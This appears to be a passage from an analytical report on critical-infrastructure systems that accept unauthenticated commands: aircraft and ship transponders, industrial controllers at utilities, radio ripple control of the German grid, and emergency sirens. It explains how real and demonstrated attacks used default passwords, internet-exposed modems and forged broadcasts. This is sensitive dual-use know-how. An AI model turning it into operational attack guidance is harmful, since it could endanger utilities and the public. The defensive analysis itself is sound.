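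It is less clear whether the equipment interfered with TCAS by accident or imitated an aircraft on purpose. Cruz called the effect inadvertent (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) argues for imitation. The affected aircraft had broadcast messages about their alerts, and 106 of the 110 collected gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 feet. The distances did not fit a single stationary object, and a real aircraft keeping pace that closely should have been visible in the good weather. The researchers concluded that a ground transmitter had probably sent replies that made it appear to be a nearby aircraft. They then reproduced the effect in a shielded enclosure.

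Their technical case is persuasive, because random interference is very unlikely to produce the same altitude for three hours. Their evidence for calling the event a cyberattack is much weaker. An anti-drone system operating outside its limits would fit the same data, as they acknowledge, and nobody has shown that its operators meant to affect airliners. Either way, CISA's reassurance did not hold up well, because the false signals had triggered resolution advisories on passenger flights in service and apparently came from within the same government department as CISA.

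### How AIS works and who falsifies it

Ships use AIS to broadcast their identity, position, course, speed, dimensions and voyage details. As with ADS-B, a transponder takes the position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it to everyone in range. The crew types in some of the voyage details. Coast Guard Proceedings (2014), a US Coast Guard magazine, describes preventing collisions as a main purpose of AIS. Coastal authorities also use it to manage traffic, and commercial tracking services get their data from receivers on shore and on satellites. According to *A Security Evaluation of AIS, Automated Identification System* (2014), more than 300,000 vessels must carry AIS.

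That paper is the conference version of *A Security Evaluation of AIS*, a report by Balduzzi, Wilhoit and Pasta published by the security company Trend Micro. The report examined both the AIS protocol and the websites that display ship traffic. At a conference in October 2013, the researchers showed that they could place invented ships anywhere in the world, change a real ship's name or speed, and create false navigation marks. Balduzzi called AIS "fundamentally broken".

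Shipping analysts replied that this exaggerated the danger, according to Professional Mariner's *Web-based AIS fails hack security test, but navigation not threatened*. They had a point about the websites, because a ship's officers receive AIS by radio, so a false ship that exists only on a public web page cannot mislead them. But the researchers had also found weaknesses in the protocol, and a forged radio message reaches the bridge.

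Sanctions evasion poses a different problem because the ship's own operator deliberately sends false reports from a genuine transponder. Before the war on Iran, tankers carrying Iranian oil under US sanctions often reported false positions or took the identities of demolished ships, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). Authentication would make it harder to use another ship's identity, but it would do little about false positions, because the operator would hold a valid key and could use it to sign a false report.

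Outsiders have also faked position reports for ships without their involvement. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. The analyst Bjorn Bergman found false tracks for dozens of other naval vessels, mostly from NATO countries. Nobody has publicly proved who made them. A false track could serve as a pretext for a confrontation or as evidence of a provocation that never happened. Signing AIS broadcasts would help prevent this, provided that navies kept their keys safe.

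In November 2026, some tracking services showed a large Iranian oil tanker, the *Khat Shekan* ("line breaker"), leaving the Persian Gulf and passing the US naval blockade, which would have been a first since the United States reimposed it in July. The ship may not exist. According to a Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, it had no record of earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, the identifier that a vessel keeps throughout its working life. The tracking service MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was false. Analysts suspected that Tehran wanted to show that it could still confuse those monitoring the strait, though Iran's foreign ministry had not responded to questions. If the analysts are right, even authentication might not have prevented the false signal, because each country assigns identities to its own ships and a government that wanted to invent a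 tanker could probably give it a valid key too.

### Interference in the Gulf

Spoofed satellite navigation signals affect far more ships than either kind of deliberate AIS forgery. In June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the reported positions of ships across the Gulf. On 17 June two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided off the United Arab Emirates and caught fire. Days earlier, tracking data had shown the *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. The Emirati energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference may have contributed, but it is not an established cause.

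The problem came back with the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, described the interference as recurring (JMIC, 2026). In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported interference with the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz. Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

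The war also gave honest crews a reason to switch AIS off, since broadcasting a ship's position helps attackers find it. In its notice, JMIC lists three attacks on ships in the strait within four days, one of them fatal, and expects vessels to keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats". The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* describes more ships passing with AIS off, and more false signals, after renewed attacks. A ship with no AIS track could therefore be smuggling or trying to avoid attack. Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, advises that a captain who switches AIS off for safety should be able to prove that reason later.

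### What limits the damage

Near a busy airport, controllers can compare an ADS-B report with radar. A ghost aircraft that produces no radar return looks suspicious, and they can ask nearby crews what they see. These checks take a little time, but pilots must respond to a TCAS resolution advisory immediately. In Washington, tower controllers told crews that they knew of no traffic between them and the airport, and the pilots saw nothing outside. The advisory took precedence over both, so the crews could not wait to check whether it was real.

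Procedures that limit false alarms can also suppress real warnings. TCAS silences its spoken warnings at low altitude, where crews are busy landing. Wise (2025), in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*, notes that the airliner in the January collision received a spoken "traffic" warning 19 seconds before impact, but that this feature suppressed the later ones.

Over the ocean, controllers have no radar to compare with ADS-B. A real aircraft that reports the wrong position is more dangerous there than a ghost aircraft, because other aircraft cannot collide with a ghost. TCAS gives some protection because it measures the distance to a nearby transponder instead of relying on the reported position. Satellite operators can also check a reported position against measurements of the signal. Without such checks, a controller who separates aircraft using ADS-B alone can only confirm a position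 by asking the crew, who may have been misled by the same spoofed receiver.

A ship's crew has more time than an airliner's crew and can see more for itself. A ship at 20 knots covers about 600 metres in a minute, while a cruising airliner covers 15 km. The bridge has its own radar and is supposed to have a lookout, and neither depends on AIS or satellites. An invented ship returns no radar echo, so an alert officer should be able to dismiss it in open water. This is harder at night in a crowded strait, where the radar screen is full of real echoes and the electronic chart may also show the ship's own position incorrectly. The retraining that Harding describes is meant to rebuild a safeguard that weakened while satellite navigation worked well.

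Sanctions officials, insurers and oil traders follow ships from a distance and can't see them directly, so they start with AIS and have to buy or request satellite images when they doubt it. As Sharma points out, radar and satellites can still detect a tanker with AIS off, but someone has to be looking in the right place.

Counts of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz can miss many ships. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from a British naval office that advises merchant shipping, used only AIS data and counted 21 ships entering the Gulf and 18 leaving in the week to 7 August 2026, about 4 per cent of the pre-war average. Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from a ship-tracking company, listed three ships in each direction on 17 September. A week later, JMIC compared independent tracking data, which showed single-digit numbers in each direction, with US naval data, which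 showed about 30 transits a day. Single-digit numbers each way add up to at most 18 transits, so if both figures are daily counts, the tracking data missed at least two ships in five.

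## Industrial protocols that accept commands from anyone who can connect

The programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs a pump or a valve cannot independently check the messages it receives, the way a ship's officer can check a report by looking out of the window. Most older models carry out any correctly formed message that reaches them over the network.

### How a control room reads and writes values

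A PLC keeps its working values in numbered places in its memory. Some hold sensor readings, such as the level in a tank. Others hold the state of an output, such as whether a pump is running, or a setting, such as the level at which the pump should start. Software in the control room requests the readings every few seconds and shows them on the operator's screen. When the operator enters a new setting, the software sends a write, a request to replace a stored value. The PLC replaces the value and confirms the change.

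The American manufacturer Modicon published Modbus in 1979. Modbus requests contain no user name, password or message authentication code, so a PLC accepts commands from any device that can connect to it, whether that is the control room's computer or a stranger's laptop on the same network.

Electricity companies run substations with DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104. Devices using these protocols can report a change without waiting for a request and include the time it happened. For important commands, an operator can send one message to select a circuit breaker and a second to operate it. This protects against operator mistakes and garbled messages but not against forgery, since an attacker can send both messages. The original versions of both protocols don't verify the sender, so a device accepts commands from whoever opened the connection.

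The protocols of Siemens and Rockwell Automation, the maker of Allen-Bradley controllers, carry programs as well as values. An engineer can use the same connection to copy a PLC's program, change it and load the new version. Many older models accept this from anyone with the manufacturer's programming software unless the owner has set a password. Newer models offer better protection, but the owner often has to switch it on. The security firm Forescout warns that exposing Rockwell's protocol to the internet opens an unauthenticated path to the device. Depending on how the owner configured the controller, a stranger can read information about it or change its configuration.

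### Why an accepted write may change nothing

A PLC controls the pump that fills a hypothetical water tank. Its program runs ten times a second, starting the pump when the level falls below 2 metres and stopping it at 4 metres. With the tank at 4 metres, an intruder writes "on" to the pump's output, and the PLC confirms the write. Within a tenth of a second, the program reads the level again and overwrites the intruder's value with "off", so the motor may never start.

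A changed setting lasts longer, because the program itself then keeps the pump running, for example if the intruder raises the stopping level from 4 metres to 9. But many tanks also have a float switch wired straight into the pump's power supply, which works regardless of the PLC. If the switch is at 4.5 metres, the pump stops after an hour. Without a float switch, a tank 6 metres deep would still take four hours to overflow, and an operator might well notice before then.

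The PLC's confirmation therefore proves only that a number in its memory changed. The program, the safety equipment or an operator may still prevent any physical effect, so a demonstration that ends with an accepted write does not prove that the attack would have one.

This protection is weaker against commands that take effect at once and that nothing reverses automatically. A substation ordered to open a breaker will do so, as designed, and the breaker will usually stay open until someone closes it. An intruder who can replace the PLC's program can also remove whatever protection the program provided, leaving only safeguards that don't depend on it, such as the float switch.

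### What failed in the main attacks

An attacker has to reach the controller and then get it to execute commands. Either step may exploit a protocol with no authentication, an unchanged default password, or a software flaw.

On 17 December 2016, the Industroyer malware cut power to part of Kyiv by commanding circuit breakers at a transmission substation to open. The attackers had already broken into the network of Ukraine's national grid company, from which they could reach the substation. The malware could communicate in several industrial protocols, including IEC 60870-5-104. It did not need to exploit a flaw in them, because the substation's equipment carried out its commands as if they came from the control room. Staff restored power in a little over an hour by operating the equipment by hand.

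Industroyer also had a component meant to exploit a known software flaw in Siemens protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. The component failed because its makers had made a mistake. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had hoped operators would restore power while the relays were disabled, which could have damaged equipment. If Slowik is right, the attackers wanted much more than an hour's outage, but only the part of the attack that used the protocols as designed succeeded.

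In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos linked the outage to malware it named FrostyGoop, which sends Modbus commands. The heating company's controllers accepted the commands and began to give wrong measurements and malfunction. The intruders had probably entered the network nine months earlier through a flaw in an internet-facing router, and nothing inside the network kept them from reaching the controllers. Fixing the router would have closed one way in, but the controllers would still have accepted commands from anyone who reached them another way. The intruders had also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that gave operators less information, so it is hard to say how much of the outage the Modbus commands caused on their own.

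Default passwords played a larger part in the attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, which struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million people. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, found that the attackers had used default passwords to get into much of the farms' control equipment. They then damaged the equipment's software, which cut off the grid operator's contact with the sites, although the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to erase data.

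Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while Dragos and the security company ESET favoured Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind Industroyer. The Polish devices did require a login, but a default password was enough.

Iranian attackers exploited the same weakness in a campaign that began in November 2023. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, reports that a group known as CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The group, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, replaced the controllers' programs with its own. One victim was a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

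That advisory, AA26-097A, mainly concerns a later campaign that had begun by March 2026. The agencies published it on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July, adding Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers to the Rockwell models. The attackers used rented servers outside the United States to connect to misconfigured, internet-exposed PLCs at water utilities, energy companies and local governments. They copied the controllers' programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and falsified the values on operators' screens. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

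At one site, they loaded a program that kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. During the campaign they also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example of a water plant whose staff might not notice dangerous levels of chemicals. In the tank example, this attacker would have rewritten the program that corrects a false "on" and made the screen show 4 metres throughout, leaving only the float switch as protection.

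The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software, so they did not have to learn the details of each protocol. Commercial software had already removed much of the need for rare skills before an advisory on AI-written scripts came out in August 2026.

### The attacks on US water systems in July 2026

Four days after the agencies expanded their advisory, intruders began locking American water utilities out of their controllers. They attacked more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota on Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) quotes the mayor of Braham, a small city whose staff discovered the attack early on Monday. The staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the treatment plant within about 90 minutes, while the city's water tower supplied residents.

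Forescout reports that the attack in Plymouth affected two water towers and 14 lift stations, which pump sewage to higher ground. The city's water supply continued. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also confirmed that their operations were affected. No Minnesota city reported a decline in water quality, and the state did not ask residents to change how they used water.

Other states had worse effects. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026), an announcement of 30 July, lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects utilities reported. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water. On the same day, CISA (2026) confirmed that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to run equipment by hand for a sustained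 period. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) also cites US officials on the notices and the manual operation.

The number of states is less certain. The FBI and EPA counted at least seven. ABC News reported at least 12 within days, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Forescout and CyberScoop attribute the higher figure to the FBI and EPA announcement, but the 30 July text of that announcement gives seven.

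A national total was not available until late August. CISA had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline slightly overstates the count, because CISA counted systems and one utility can own several. The total includes both attempted and successful attacks, and because it starts on July 1, it may include targets of the earlier campaign.

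#### How the lock-outs worked

The intruders connected to the controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. The control room kept sending requests to the old address and got no reply. Engineers then needed a password they didn't have. The FBI and EPA say the intruders also turned password protection on, so at least some owners had apparently left it off. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites.

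The FBI had seen this behaviour only on two older Rockwell families, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. Rockwell stopped selling the 1100 in 2022 and no longer issues security fixes for it. But Forescout found no confirmation that the intruders had exploited any software flaw, and concluded that they could have caused the reported effects without one.

A PLC that has lost contact with its control room can often keep running its program, so losing control of a device does not necessarily interrupt the water supply. According to the FBI and EPA, the damage depended on the controller's model, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and what that equipment did. The utility's ability to switch to manual operation also mattered.

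Manual operation takes a lot of work when the equipment is spread across a city. Checking each of Plymouth's 16 affected sites every four hours would require 96 visits a day. A large utility might manage that for a week, but for a small town with two or three operators, even a few such sites could take up most of the working day.

#### The modems

Most of the targeted systems were PLCs connected directly to cellular modems. A water tower or lift station may be kilometres from the control room, and a modem with a mobile data plan is often the cheapest way to reach it. If the mobile network gives the modem a public internet address and the modem forwards incoming messages, anyone can contact the PLC behind it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the affected controllers had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet.

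Owners don't always know that these modems exist. CISA warned that an operator, supplier or contractor might have installed one without recording it, and that routine security scans could miss it, so it told even utilities with mature security programmes to check their connections. Contractors may also have given many customers the same setup. The FBI and EPA saw similar setups at several victims and thought this could let an attacker repeat a successful attack elsewhere.

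In a separate case in August, the FBI investigated a data breach at another supplier, a small Kansas company that makes technology for water utilities. *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny* (Vicens, 2026) reported that the breach was apparently not part of the suspected Iranian campaign.

#### How serious the attacks were

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the attackers targeted fewer than one in a thousand. But many of those systems are tiny, and some may have no remotely controlled equipment, so the attackers targeted a higher share of the vulnerable systems.

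*The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits manual operation and backup water supplies with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. It is right that manual operation helps, as Braham's 90-minute recovery suggests. But the FBI and EPA had reported flooding, so the precautions did not work everywhere, and the boil-water notices show that some utilities could not rule out contamination.

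Altering programs in the spring campaign was more dangerous than locking owners out, and might have done more harm, because operators could go on trusting a screen that looked normal. When owners are locked out, staff notice within minutes and go to the site.

#### Who was responsible

US intelligence agencies judged within days that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The two countries were at war, and American agencies had just warned that Iranian attackers were targeting this kind of equipment. Slowik, by then at the intelligence company Dataminr, went further and blamed the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

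CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, but the claim is weak evidence because, as CSIS points out, Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks to frighten the public. President Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, an accusation the state's governor, Tim Walz, immediately rejected. CSIS speculates that Trump may have wanted to protect negotiations with Iran by playing down its role.

The technical evidence points towards Iran but is not conclusive. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos saw the same pattern in attacks in March and in Minnesota, which involved small utilities with internet-exposed controllers and default passwords. "It's very low-hanging fruit," he told reporters. That pattern fits CyberAv3ngers, but also any other attacker looking for easy targets.

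The advisory on the spring campaign, however, lists other controller models, and the attackers in that campaign mostly altered programs and displays instead of locking owners out. Forescout found no confirmed link between the two sets of attacks.

Later evidence strengthens the case that the group had the means to carry out the July attacks. On 30 November, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months assembling servers and engineering software for several makes of controller. The targets included US water utilities, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). This does not prove that the group carried out the attacks, which needed far less preparation.

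The US government appears not to have published a formal attribution of the July attacks. They are still usually described as "Iran-linked", as in the late November article *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). Iran is the most likely culprit, but the controllers' records are unlikely to settle the question, because a device that doesn't check who is connecting has little to record about the sender.

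### How many controllers are exposed

Several companies continually scan internet addresses and record what responds. Anyone can search the resulting indexes, so exposed controllers are no longer protected by being slow to find.

On 3 August 2026, Forescout found 4,407 internet-facing Rockwell controllers in one such index, including 2,844 in the United States, 513 in Canada and 146 in Spain. More than 70 per cent of the American devices were on the networks of large mobile carriers. Half of all the controllers found were MicroLogix 1400s, one of the two families that the July attackers targeted.

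Other counts from the same months differ. Adrian Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, compares several in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026). VPNCentral's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* reports a count that the scanning company Censys published in April.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, in VPNCentral | April | 5,219 | 3,891 |
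| Censys, in Cheek | 30 July | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| Flare, in Cheek | July to August | not given | 1,610 |
| Forescout | 3 August | 4,407 | 2,844 |

For the United States in late July and early August, the largest of these counts is about 1.8 times the smallest. The choice of search query probably explains most of this gap. Flare and Forescout used the same index, but Flare searched for a product label and Forescout for the manufacturer's name, and Forescout's result is within 4 per cent of the Censys figure. Cheek describes the counts as differing by a factor of two and a half, but that compares different dates and mixes worldwide with American totals.

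#### What the counts overstate

A count of internet addresses can overstate the number of sites, because one pumping station may have several devices, each with its own address. Carriers often assign those addresses in sequence, so Cheek merged close neighbours in a sample of 434 American addresses and got 285 groups. The same ratio would reduce the Censys total for July to about 1,900 sites. Cheek gives a range of 1,600 to 2,100, with moderate confidence, because the sample was not random and neighbouring addresses sometimes belong to unrelated customers.

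The device that responds is often a modem. Of 4,131 addresses in the Censys data, 1,503 (36 per cent) were running the management software of two modem brands. A controller is normally connected behind such a modem, so the exposure is real, but an owner who secures only the controller may leave the modem open.

Some of the apparent controllers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Cheek found 42 supposed controllers that shared one invented serial number and ran on rented cloud servers, and another 15 that shared a second number. Real controllers have their own serial numbers and are installed in places like factories and pumping stations. Removing suspected decoys lowered Flare's American total only from 1,610 to 1,512. But it cut the number of ControlLogix controllers, a larger Rockwell model, by more than a third, so decoys can badly distort the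 count for a single product.

Maps based on these scans can also show devices in the wrong place. A mobile carrier routes traffic from a wide area through a few hubs, so a map may show a rural pumping station in the city where its carrier has a hub.

#### What the counts miss

A search for newer protocols misses controllers that use older ones. Cheek searched separately for two old Rockwell controller families and found 41 devices in the United States, 34 of which were missing from the main data. Scans also miss equipment on carriers' private networks, though strangers on the internet can't reach it either. Some reachable devices accept a connection without identifying themselves, so nobody can classify them.

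A larger gap evidently comes from devices that are online only part of the time. Flare found 1,512 American controllers at a single point in time, but 2,810 over a month. Devices that changed addresses could have been counted twice, but only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices appeared at more than one address.

This makes short-term trends hard to interpret. The Censys count for the United States fell by 24 per cent between April and the end of July, perhaps because owners had responded to the April advisory, or because more links happened to be down on the second date. Forescout's longer series is better evidence of a real decline, falling by 47 per cent from 7,814 controllers in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Its August figure was 238 higher than June's, but intermittent links could easily explain a change that small.

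None of these counts covers every manufacturer. In 2024 Dragos put the number of internet-exposed Modbus devices worldwide at more than 46,000, which probably also includes some decoys and duplicates.

A scan also does not reveal which controllers intruders have entered. Forescout found 22 exposed Rockwell devices in cities affected by the July campaign, but could not tell whether the attackers had accessed them. It ran the search a week after the first attacks, and by then some victims had probably disconnected their controllers, so the results would have missed them. A utility that scans its own addresses only once may similarly miss a controller with an intermittent connection, so Cheek advises checking on more than one day.

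## Broadcast commands to power grids and warning sirens

Some power companies and cities send commands by broadcast, so that one transmission reaches every receiver in range, as Poland's radio-stop does. An intruder who attacks controllers over the internet, by contrast, has to connect to each one separately. Wireless Netcontrol's *Funkrundsteuerung integrierbar*, a press release from a German equipment maker, calls broadcasting the simplest infrastructure imaginable and describes a siren as a kind of "acoustic" broadcasting. The sender needs no line to each device and no reply from it. If the receivers don't authenticate the message, a forger has the same advantage, and a single false command can have a very wide effect.

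### Radio ripple control

Electricity companies began using ripple control about a century ago to switch equipment remotely. They sent tones along the power lines to receivers that acted on them. Radio ripple control sends similar commands by longwave radio, which carries for hundreds of kilometres. The Munich company EFR runs such a system from transmitters at Frankfurt, Magdeburg and Budapest. EFR has at least 300 customers, mostly energy companies, and says the system has 1.35 million receivers.

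If the solar plants in one district are producing more than the local lines can carry, the grid company can send EFR a command addressed to plants of a certain type and size there, and EFR broadcasts it. Every receiver in range picks up the command, but only those in the addressed group open or close a switch, which disconnects the plant or reduces its output. Other commands turn on street lamps, start heat pumps or change a household's meter to the night tariff.

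If the signal disappears, a receiver can fall back on a schedule stored in its memory, as EFR explains. This keeps the street lamps working when a transmitter fails, but it does not protect against a false signal, which the receiver treats as real.

### The BlinkenCity research

On 28 December 2024, Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette spoke about this system at 38C3, a hackers' congress in Hamburg. According to the abstract of their talk, *BlinkenCity* (2024), they set out to discuss whether the system's weaknesses could be used to cause a blackout or turn a city's lamps into an art installation. The project began with a broken street lamp in Berlin whose missing cover exposed the receiver inside.

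Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), an edited transcript of the talk, describes how they bought receivers from several manufacturers and worked out the two command formats in use. Neither format, as deployed, requires proof of who sent the command. In their laboratory they could operate the receivers' switches at will. In one demonstration they used a hand-held device with a range of about a metre to disconnect a solar installation that was feeding about 2.5 kilowatts into the grid.

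#### How they estimated the power

To judge whether the same weakness could cause a blackout, Bräunlein and Melette needed to know how much power the receivers control. Neither EFR nor Germany's network regulator had a figure, so the pair made their own estimate.

For the smallest solar plants, the researchers used an entry in the national register of power plants that records whether the energy company can control the plant remotely. For plants of 30 to 100 kilowatts, the law requires remote control, and most owners comply by using ripple control. The researchers found that some plants above 100 kilowatts used the radio too, even though they also need a more advanced two-way link. In a video about one solar park, four receivers controlled about 80 megawatts. For wind, the researchers looked up the current capacity of five companies that EFR had named as examples, but could not confirm that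 all five still used the system. For heating and other loads, they combined various statistics.

The total in Germany was about 60 gigawatts (GW). A command could switch off about 40 GW of solar and wind generation and switch on 20 GW of load.

This total is probably too high for any particular moment. A plant's registered capacity is its maximum output, and solar and wind plants rarely all run at full power together. Solar output also peaks in summer, when electric heaters use little power. But the estimate leaves out biogas plants and the other countries where EFR's receivers operate (Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia).

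#### What the grid can absorb

Power generation has to match consumption from second to second. When it falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz (Hz). According to Positive Security, operators call on reserves below 49.8 Hz, and at 49 Hz the grid starts cutting off customers automatically to keep the rest of the grid running. At 47.5 Hz, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and operators have to restart the grid from scratch.

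Bräunlein and Melette calculated that a fully loaded European grid would need to lose 18 GW for its frequency to fall by 1 Hz, which would start the automatic cuts. They estimated that the controllable power is more than three times that. They added that a large loss in one region can also overload the lines that bring in power from other regions. In 2006, overloads spread after operators switched off a single line to let a cruise ship pass.

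The operators of the continental grid jointly hold about 3 GW of reserve that responds automatically within seconds. They chose that amount to cover the sudden loss of two very large generating units. The German broadcaster DW reports an expert estimate that an attacker using hacked solar systems would need 6 to 10 GW to seriously affect the grid.

| | Gigawatts | Compared with the reserve |
|---|---|---|
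| Solar installation in the demonstration | 0.0000025 | less than a millionth |
| Automatic reserve | 3 | equal |
| Sudden loss in Poland in 2021 | about 3 | about equal |
| Serious effect on the grid, in DW | 6 to 10 | 2 to 3 times |
| Fall of 1 Hz, in Positive Security | 18 | 6 times |
| Controllable power, in Positive Security | 60 | 20 times |

The Polish loss lowered the frequency by 0.16 Hz, or 1 Hz for roughly every 19 GW lost, which is close to the researchers' figure of 18 GW. But the reserve could cover that loss. Once the reserve is fully in use, a further shortfall should lower the frequency faster, which may be why the experts cited by DW gave a lower figure.

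So even if the 60 GW figure is several times too high, the remaining power would still be enough to cause serious trouble. The argument is weaker on whether an attacker could reach that many receivers at once. A forged signal has to be stronger at each receiver than EFR's own, and EFR's transmitters are powerful. In the researchers' simulations, a rival transmitter could override the real one in only part of Germany, so an attacker would need several large installations working together. In their only outdoor trial, the researchers transmitted at one watt on an amateur band and did not try to override EFR's signal.

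They thought a state could manage this but would more plausibly take over EFR's own systems. The false commands would then come from the real transmitter, and authentication would help only if the energy companies held the keys themselves and EFR just passed on their messages.

#### The replies

Der Spiegel asked Albert Moser, a professor at RWTH Aachen University, for an independent opinion. According to Positive Security, Moser agreed that an attack on this scale could black out all of Europe, which has never happened. He took the scale as given, so his opinion supports the claim that losing that many gigawatts could cause a blackout, but not the claim that anyone could switch that many at once.

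According to the researchers, EFR's position changed over time. When they contacted the company in September 2024, it said it already knew the protocol was unencrypted and open to certain attacks. University researchers had identified the problem in 2013, and by 2015 EFR had developed an encrypted version, but no customer would pay for it. The company also said very large power plants should not be using the receivers, and later told its customers to stop using them there.

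EFR then brought in lawyers to try to prevent the talk. In one letter, they conceded that an attack was possible with "many suitable transmitting stations over 200 meters high". Hours before the talk, the company publicly denied that the scenario was possible. Bräunlein and Melette treat the two statements as a contradiction. The statements are easier to reconcile if EFR meant that nobody could build so many tall stations unnoticed. That is a reasonable objection to the rival-transmitter scenario, but it does not address the takeover of EFR's own systems.

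The 2015 version failed to sell, perhaps because each energy company would have had to pay for new protection against a blackout that would have affected everyone. Hamburg had described radio ripple control as future-proof and finished moving its street lighting to it only months before the talk. Germany has since begun installing smart-meter systems that can replace the radio receivers, and EFR sells software that controls both from one screen.

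### The Dallas sirens

A false command to a siren is much easier to send than one that could destabilize a continental grid, because one city's sirens are close together. At 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 of Dallas's tornado sirens went off, and they sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. Security Magazine's *Computer Hack Sets off 156 Emergency Sirens across Dallas* (2017) reports that engineers had to shut down the sirens' radio system by hand to silence them.

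Someone set off Dallas's emergency sirens by sending the activation signal by radio, without breaking into any computer. The city at first described a hack of the system that communicated with the sirens (see the emergency manager's account in *Not so silent night*, Stengle, 2017), but corrected this within days. *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack* (Campus Safety, 2017) reports that, according to a city spokeswoman, staff had not set the system to use an encrypted signal. Dallas is therefore a clear case of an unauthenticated control channel.

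The city finished the repair in late May, about seven weeks after the attack, which was quick for this kind of equipment. It announced that the sirens now had "constant encrypted communication" (KFYO's *Security Upgrades Added to Dallas Emergency Siren System*). A single owner controlled the transmitters and all the receivers, so nobody had to wait for another company to upgrade.

The city did not announce enough detail about the repair to show whether it closed the gap. The radio security company Bastille (2017) warned that badly implemented encryption can still allow replay, and an attacker can set off a siren just by replaying an activation signal.

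San Francisco's sirens had the same problem as those in Dallas. In April 2018 Balint Seeber, a researcher at the same company, reported that they and other sirens made by ATI Systems accepted unencrypted radio commands that an outsider could forge. Seeber had told ATI beforehand, and it developed a fix.

### Sirens in Germany

On a Saturday evening in January 2026, sirens sounded in the German city of Halle although neither the city nor the state had triggered them. heise online's *False alarm* reports that the city thought an outside attack highly probable. Similar incidents occurred elsewhere in Saxony-Anhalt, Saxony and Lower Saxony, and in some, the sirens also broadcast spoken announcements of a nonexistent emergency.

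The cause is less clear than in Dallas. DFV's *Sicherung von Sirenenwarnsystemen* (2026), a statement by an expert committee of the German fire services, found the same faults in every case. The owners had left unnecessary interfaces switched on, had not installed updates regularly, had no ongoing process for finding weaknesses, and had not secured the transmission path all the way to the siren. The last fault could mean missing authentication, but any of the others could have let an intruder into the computers that send the commands.

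German sirens also have no single owner, unlike those in Dallas, which belong to the city. A control centre usually triggers the siren, the district provides the network, and the municipality maintains the siren. The committee noted that Germany's rules on critical infrastructure do not explicitly cover municipal bodies, which have to devise their own protection and often lack the money and expertise to do so. It asked for mandatory security checks and subsidies to help districts move to secure transmission.

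### Hijacked emergency broadcasts

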